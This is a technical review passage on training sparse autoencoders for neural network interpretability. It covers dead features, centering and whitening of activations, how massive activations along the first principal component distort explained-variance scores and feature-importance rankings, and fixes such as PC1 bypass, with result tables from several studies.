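The smallest centered dictionary outperformed the largest uncentered one. Part of the gain may come from having more live features, since each might match a concept. But a low death rate is not enough. Applying LayerNorm to the inputs cut ESM3's death rate to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than with no preprocessing.

Centering can also backfire if a few extreme vectors distort the mean, as in cloud C, where subtracting it gives the ordinary points a large offset. The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, stays within about 0.3 of the cube's center. The choice made little difference in 15 of the 19 models. In the other four, Simon and colleagues found these shares of dead features at initialization, each measured in the layer where the two methods differed most:

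| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The first two are vision models and the last two are language models. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default.

Centering doesn't prevent features from dying during training. In a centered ReLU SAE with no dead features at the start, a strong L1 penalty still killed about 80% of the features. In JumpReLU SAEs, each feature must exceed a learned threshold to activate. With centering, none of their features died on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 were active on each input instead of the intended 64.

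### Deaths from low-rank activations

Features can also die when the activations vary mostly in a few directions. Cloud B, (±10, ±1, ±1), has no offset, but a feature along (1, 0, 0) has a value of 10 on half of the points, and a feature along (−1, 0, 0) has a value of 10 on the other half. A feature along (0, 1, 0) never exceeds 1, so with $k=1$ it is never selected.

For a general covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of a feature's reading is $w^\top\Sigma w$. Across random features, this variance typically differs by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/\text{PR}}$, where PR, the participation ratio, is much smaller than $d$. The variances differ by about 10% when PR is 200, which keeps the competition fairly even, and by about 100% when PR is 2, which gives some features a large advantage.

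Evo1, a DNA model, is the clearest real example. Four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Centering reduced the share of dead SAE features at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Whitening reduced the initial share to zero, while standardizing each coordinate reduced it only to 49%, because the strong directions do not lie along the axes. The drawback of whitening is that the SAE must then reconstruct weak directions as accurately as strong ones.

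Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions, but their results show that this threshold is only a rough guide. After centering, 2.3% of features were dead in an early layer of DINOv2-L with an effective rank of 1.3%, compared with 21% in an early layer of ESM3 with an effective rank of 1.4%.

Milder forms of low rank are also associated with dead features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features.

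Their remedy, *Active Subspace Initialization*, projects the initial feature directions onto the strongest components of the activations, without changing the activations. They combined it with SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates only the weights with nonzero gradients, so that old momentum does not keep changing the weights of inactive features. Together, these reduced the share of dead features in a million-feature SAE from 87% to under 1%. At that size, the initialization alone left more features dead than AuxK did but gave better reconstructions, so some of the features AuxK revives evidently contribute little.

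Wang and colleagues say they have not established why low rank and dead features go together. Their encoder, as they define it, does not subtract a bias from its input, so a common offset could explain some of the dead features. Measuring $\gamma$ for the same attention outputs would help separate the effect of an offset from that of low rank. Simon and colleagues found that the method worked on Evo1 only when it confined all the features to one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

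*D-Scope* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion transformers, also suggests that centering is not always enough to bring most features into use. In layer 2, subtracting the mean raised the share of features in use from 1.5% to 7.4% in a TopK SAE and from 3.4% to 9.9% in an SAE with an L1 penalty.

### How published projects set their biases

SAE projects have handled the offset in different ways. Bricken and colleagues subtracted a learned bias initialized at the geometric median, and Gao and colleagues later did the same. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* dropped the subtraction. The January 2025 issue also omitted it but set the encoder biases from data. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, and *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of them, subtracted a learned bias during training. Delisle and Tan subtracted a fixed mean.

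| Project | Subtracted before the encoder | Starting values | Other steps against dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Learned bias | Geometric median | Resets dead features during training |
| Gao and colleagues | Learned bias | Geometric median | AuxK; encoder starts as transpose of decoder |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Nothing | Both biases at zero | L1 penalty starts at zero and rises |
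| Anthropic, January 2025 | Nothing | Decoder bias at zero; encoder biases set from data | Small penalty that pushes inactive features toward firing |
| Delisle and Tan | Fixed training mean | Learned biases at zero | – |

Gao and colleagues also subtract a mean from each input, but this is the per-token mean used in LayerNorm, so the common offset remains. The initial value of their learned bias removes that offset.

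Anthropic reported less than 1% dead features in April 2024 without centering. The ReLU formula is consistent with this if the offset is small, since it predicts only 1.7% dead features at $\gamma = 2$. The same recipe could fail on a model like AlphaFold3.

The 2025 method sets each feature's initial encoder bias so that the feature fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of a data sample, where $m$ is the number of features. With a million features, each initially fires on 1% of inputs. This compensates for the constant part $w_i\cdot\mu$ without estimating $\mu$. It also adjusts for differences in variance, so it should prevent features from being dead at the start because of low rank.

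A learned bias can itself introduce a small offset. Bricken and colleagues found many features that almost never fired, and a replication showed that these features had nearly identical encoder directions. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* traced the similarity to neurons that were only weakly active. Subtracting the bias gave each of these neurons a nearly constant nonzero input, which the encoder could use as an extra negative bias. Anthropic attributed the rare firing, however, to the L1 penalty, which suppressed features before they learned a useful direction.

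The code of a released SAE does not always show whether its training used centering. After training, *Gemma Scope* folded the subtraction of the bias $b$ into the encoder biases, using the identity $W(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}} = Wx+(b_{\text{enc}}-Wb)$. The published SAEs therefore take raw activations, but their features began training on activations with the bias subtracted.

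## Massive activations and the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with few dead features can still be hard to evaluate. Researchers usually score an SAE by how much of the activations' variance it explains, and a feature by how much the language model's loss rises when that feature is removed. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations distort both scores because these activations can concentrate nearly all of a layer's variance in the first principal component.

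They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the layer had coordinates, and at most 64 features could be active on any token. They repeated most training runs with five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data.

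### Explained variance that comes from one direction

Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, and call the variance that remains after removing PC1 the *content variance*. Errors along PC1 and errors at right angles to it add up separately, so

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{content}},$$

where each $U$ is the fraction of the corresponding variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Errors along PC1 are the most costly, so training nearly eliminates them. Setting $U_{\text{PC1}}$ to zero gives

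$$\frac{U_{\text{content}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.888%, so the total score should understate the content error by a factor of about 893. The measured factor was 891. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. Reproducing PC1 alone would have explained 99.89% of the total variance.

| Model | PC1's share | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained |
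|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Qwen's SAE is the best of these six by total variance but the worst by content variance. Gemma-2-9B's is the worst by total variance. Qwen's SAE still explains more content variance than a simple alternative, 64 fixed principal components besides PC1, which left 59% of it unexplained.

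### Why important features change between runs

Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting its activation to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much the language model's loss rose. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some feature from another run.

In GPT-2, the 50 most important features recurred less reliably across runs than random features would. About 47 of them had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random features. Seven of the ten models showed this pattern, which is the opposite of what one would expect. It affects only the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% had a match, compared with 47% for the whole dictionary.

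The cause is that TopK SAEs can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose that a token's component along PC1 has size $c$. One feature that points exactly along PC1 rebuilds it with an activation of $c$. Two features of length 1, at +45° and −45° to PC1, can do the same. If $v$ is PC1's direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, then

$$d_1 = \frac{v+u}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \frac{c}{\sqrt2}\,d_1 + \frac{c}{\sqrt2}\,d_2 = c\,v .$$

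The parts along $u$ cancel. The two activations add up to $1.41c$ instead of $c$, but TopK does not penalize this because it limits only the number of active features, not the size of their activations. An L1 penalty would favor the single aligned feature. With thousands of dimensions there are infinitely many choices of $u$, so runs with different seeds learn different features.

These features also look important because removing one stops their components orthogonal to PC1 from cancelling. Removing $d_1$ leaves $\tfrac{c}{2}(v-u)$, which has only half the original PC1 component and adds a component of length $c/2$ along $u$ that was not in the original activation. On a spike token, $c$ can be in the thousands. To test this effect, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature orthogonal to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This did 97.5% as much damage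 as removing the whole features in GPT-2, 92% as much in Qwen and 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

They call these partly aligned features *tiles*. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run, but the few features that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run. On spike tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none to represent anything else.

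The result depends partly on setting activations to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero activation with one from another token where the feature fired, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match. This makes sense if spike tokens are nearly identical, because the replacement then roughly preserves the cancellation. But the figure was still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

### Penalizing large activations

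If the problem arises because TopK doesn't penalize activation size, adding an L1 penalty should reduce it. A pair of features at an angle $\theta$ to PC1 needs a total activation of $c/\cos\theta$, so the penalty favors small angles. Delisle and Tan added the penalty $\beta\sum_i z_i$ to the autoencoder loss for GPT-2. With $\beta = 0.3$, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the content error barely changed, at 13.9%.

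The penalty did not produce the single aligned feature that the argument implies. Instead, the number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Unlike before, most of them had a match in other runs.

The right strength also depends on the training setup. In another GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different settings, the same $\beta$ left nearly the whole dictionary inactive, with an average of 0.05 active features per token.

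Initializing one feature along PC1 favors the aligned solution more gently. It reduced GPT-2's typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised the top-50 figure from 5.5% to 68%, but the content error rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. ReLU SAEs, which already use an L1 penalty, scored at least 95% in all eight models tested. JumpReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features across a batch instead of for each input, showed the inversion in the models with the largest PC1.

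### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan recommend *PC1 bypass*, which takes PC1 out of the SAE's input and restores it afterward:

$$\hat x = \mu + v^\top(x-\mu)\,v + \text{SAE}\big((x-\mu) - v^\top(x-\mu)\,v\big).$$

For an existing SAE, they suggest excluding features from the ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. The table shows the percentage of features with a match in another run.

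| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 with bypass | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47 | 6 | 73 | 78 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63 | 6 | 92 | 90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62 | 4 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 100 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 40 | 95 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58 | 87 | 94 | 96 |

Excluding the aligned features removes only 0.7–3.9% of the live ones and requires no retraining, but it doesn't improve the SAE's poor reconstruction of the content. The features that take their place also matter less individually. In GPT-2, removing one raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

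Bypass requires retraining, but it also improves reconstruction. It lowered the content error by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. Inserting the reconstruction into Qwen raised loss by 0.065 with bypass and by 0.115 with the standard SAE. In GPT-2, the increase in loss was 8% smaller with bypass in one test, and there was no difference in another test that used more seeds but fewer texts.

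Bypass has a slight advantage in these comparisons because it stores PC1's value in addition to 64 features. When limited to 63 features plus PC1, it kept 99% of the improvement in content error in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

### Dropping tokens

Massive activations occur on few tokens, and in some models excluding the first position is enough to remove most of their effect on the variance. Doing so cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it works only if the text starts with the beginning-of-sequence token; otherwise, PC1 still holds 91% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position from the loss used to rank GPT-2's features, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

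They also compared several ways of preparing the training data. The table shows the content variance left unexplained and the model's loss with the reconstruction inserted.

| Training method | Qwen: content error | Qwen: loss | GPT-2: content error | GPT-2: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32% | 2.505 | 13.7% | 4.114 |
| PC1 bypass, same total budget | 20% | 2.465 | 13.4% | 4.116 |
| Whitening | 20% | 2.465 | 13.4% | 4.136 |
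| Per-token normalization | 47% | 2.656 | 13.8% | 4.129 |
| Extreme-norm tokens dropped | 25,329% | 2.866 | 7,687% | 5.320 |

An error above 100% is worse than always predicting the mean. An SAE that never trained on spike tokens reconstructs them very poorly, so their activations need to bypass the SAE unchanged. On ordinary tokens alone, excluding spike tokens from training made little difference in GPT-2 but raised Qwen's content error from 28% to 34%.

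### Normalizing each token

Scaling every token's vector to the same length keeps a few spike tokens from dominating the training loss. Gao and colleagues did this for their GPT-2 SAEs. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on hidden states from different layers, similarly rescales each token and stores the scale so that it can undo the rescaling.

Undoing the normalization multiplies the error on each token by that token's original length, so spike tokens dominate the error again. This probably explains Qwen's poor result in the table. Normalization is more useful if one also measures the error on the normalized vectors. For one of Gao and colleagues' SAEs, the content error was 10.9 times the total error at the original scale but 1.03 times after normalization.

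Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change the encoder instead of the data. A standard encoder's dot product grows with the length of the input, although the next block of the language model will normalize that length away. Apart from biases and a learned scale, they score feature $i$ by

$$\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i),$$

where $a=1$ gives the usual dot product and $a=0$ ignores length. Training settled on an $a$ of about 0.26 for Qwen3-8B. A version with a separate exponent for each feature raised accuracy on classification tasks that use a single feature from 66.7% to 81.3%, while the explained variance stayed at 77%.

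The problem extends beyond spike tokens. On the longest quarter of tokens, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as its inputs. But the gain was only 3.4 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm.

### Whitening

Whitening reduced Qwen's content error about as much as bypass did, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. The content errors were similar because the whitening used was closer to a soft version of bypass than to full whitening. To avoid amplifying noise, Delisle and Tan added 0.01% of PC1's variance to the variance of every direction before rescaling. All the content variance in Qwen is only 0.11% of the total, so at most about 11 of the other 3,583 directions can have a variance above that constant. The method therefore shrank PC1 about a hundredfold relative to most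 directions and left the relative sizes of those directions almost unchanged.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The SAEs found features in the whitened activations but were trained to reconstruct the original ones. The last two rows of the table show how well removing a few features eliminates an unwanted correlation, such as one between gender and profession, and whether removing one class's features leaves other classes unaffected.

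| SAEBench score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Eliminating a correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting only one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% improvement for ReLU in the last row, but the starting value was close to zero, and an ordinary TopK SAE scored higher than the whitened ReLU SAE. The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant for TopK. The gain in single-feature accuracy is more convincing because it was about 5 points for both types of SAE.

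The gain from whitening probably did not come from removing PC1. In Delisle and Tan's single-feature tests, bypass lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 55.5% in Pythia-160M and from 59.2% to 58.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that whitening helps by rescaling many directions.

### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also checked SAEs published by other groups. A ratio near 1 means that the total score fairly represents the content error.

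| Released SAEs | Content error divided by total error (median) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme-norm tokens removed | about 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, filtered out activations with extremely large norms during training. It reports that these came mostly from first tokens but does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. In the early and middle layers they tested, all three removed about 0.8% of tokens, or roughly one per 128-token text. The SAEs give meaningless output on these tokens, and including them raised the total error in layer 7 above 100%.

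The low ratios also depend on how they were measured. The figures for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start tokens, and those for the GPT-2 SAEs use normalized vectors. The Pythia SAE's ratio was 8.1 on 128-token texts and 1.49 on 2,049-token texts, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. An SAE with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. Llama Scope's SAEs left 32% to 44% of the content variance unexplained.

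### Dense features that are real

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many *dense* features, which they defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, reflect something real in the language model. So although many TopK features merely rebuild PC1, frequent firing alone is not a good reason to discard a feature.

Their main test used layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features, which did not happen when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features. Dense features therefore come from particular directions in the activations, not from a flaw in training.

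The researchers identified what some of the dense features do. Some track the position within a sentence or paragraph, and others fire on nouns, verbs and other meaningful words. In layer 25, a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter. Another pair of features correlates strongly with how uncertain the model's prediction is, and removing it makes the predictions more confident. This effect shrank when the researchers kept RMSNorm's scale fixed, so the model appears to use the pair to rescale the rest of the hidden state.

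PC1 is a partial exception. A pair of dense features with opposite directions consistently reconstructed most of it, but neither had a clear meaning. Delisle and Tan's Gemma-2-2B dictionary also had two features closely aligned with PC1, and both recurred in every run. The retraining test shows that the space spanned by the dense features is real, but the individual features could still be an arbitrary way of dividing it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they have explained less than half of the dense features.

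Firing rate would not identify the tiles. In Llama-3.1-8B they rarely fire except on the beginning-of-sequence token, whereas in Qwen about 27 PC1-aligned features are active on each ordinary token. It would be better to exclude features based on their alignment with PC1, which would also keep features that track position or grammar.

### What the model uses PC1 for

Bypass restores PC1 because the language model's predictions depend on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's value with its average over all tokens, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.00 to 3.19 in Gemma-2-2B. Removing a random direction changed the loss by less than 0.02.

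In some models, the only information needed from PC1 is the token's position. Replacing PC1 with a separate average for each position left Llama's loss unchanged at 2.60 and GPT-2's almost unchanged. Qwen's loss was still 4.44, so its PC1 varies in ways that position does not predict. This fits with Qwen's massive activations not being confined to the first token.

PC1 contains little information about the text's topic or sentiment. Classifiers that used only PC1 averaged 38–40% accuracy on four text classification tasks, not far above guessing, compared with 79–86% for those that used the full activations. Removing PC1 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Bypass still has a drawback for researchers who study attention sinks, because the sink signal passes around the dictionary and no feature represents it.

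Dropping whole tokens can discard much more than PC1. In vision transformers, for example, a norm filter would remove the high-norm patches, which hold information about the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses SAEs to look for that information in those patches.

### Where the correction changes little

The Gemma 2 models never showed the inversion. PC1 holds 70–78% of their variance, and at least 87% of their top 50 features had a match without any correction. The final layer of Pythia-1.4B has no problem to fix either. PC1 holds only 11% of its variance, and bypass lowered the share of its top 50 features with a match from 96% to 92%.

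Vision transformers benefit less from bypass than most language models do. In DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96% of the variance, and the content error is 26 times the total error. Bypass reduced the content error only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and the share of all features with a match in another run fell from 29% to 17%.

Better rankings yielded more useful features, but the gains varied by model. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the activations of five of the top 50 features from a sentence with a different subject. Features from the standard ranking never switched the preference in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass, the success rates rose to 7%, 38% and 2%, respectively, and excluding PC1-aligned features gave similar rates. In Gemma-2-2B, the switch worked in about 64% of cases with any of the rankings, while in Pythia-160M it never worked.

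When a classifier could choose the 20 most useful features for each task, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one point in every model. The standard dictionaries therefore already contained features useful for classification that the importance ranking had missed. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, bypass made the top features easier for another language model to describe, but in Llama-3.1-8B it made them harder to describe. Most of the general instability also remained with bypass, as only 44–68% of features across whole dictionaries had a match in another run.
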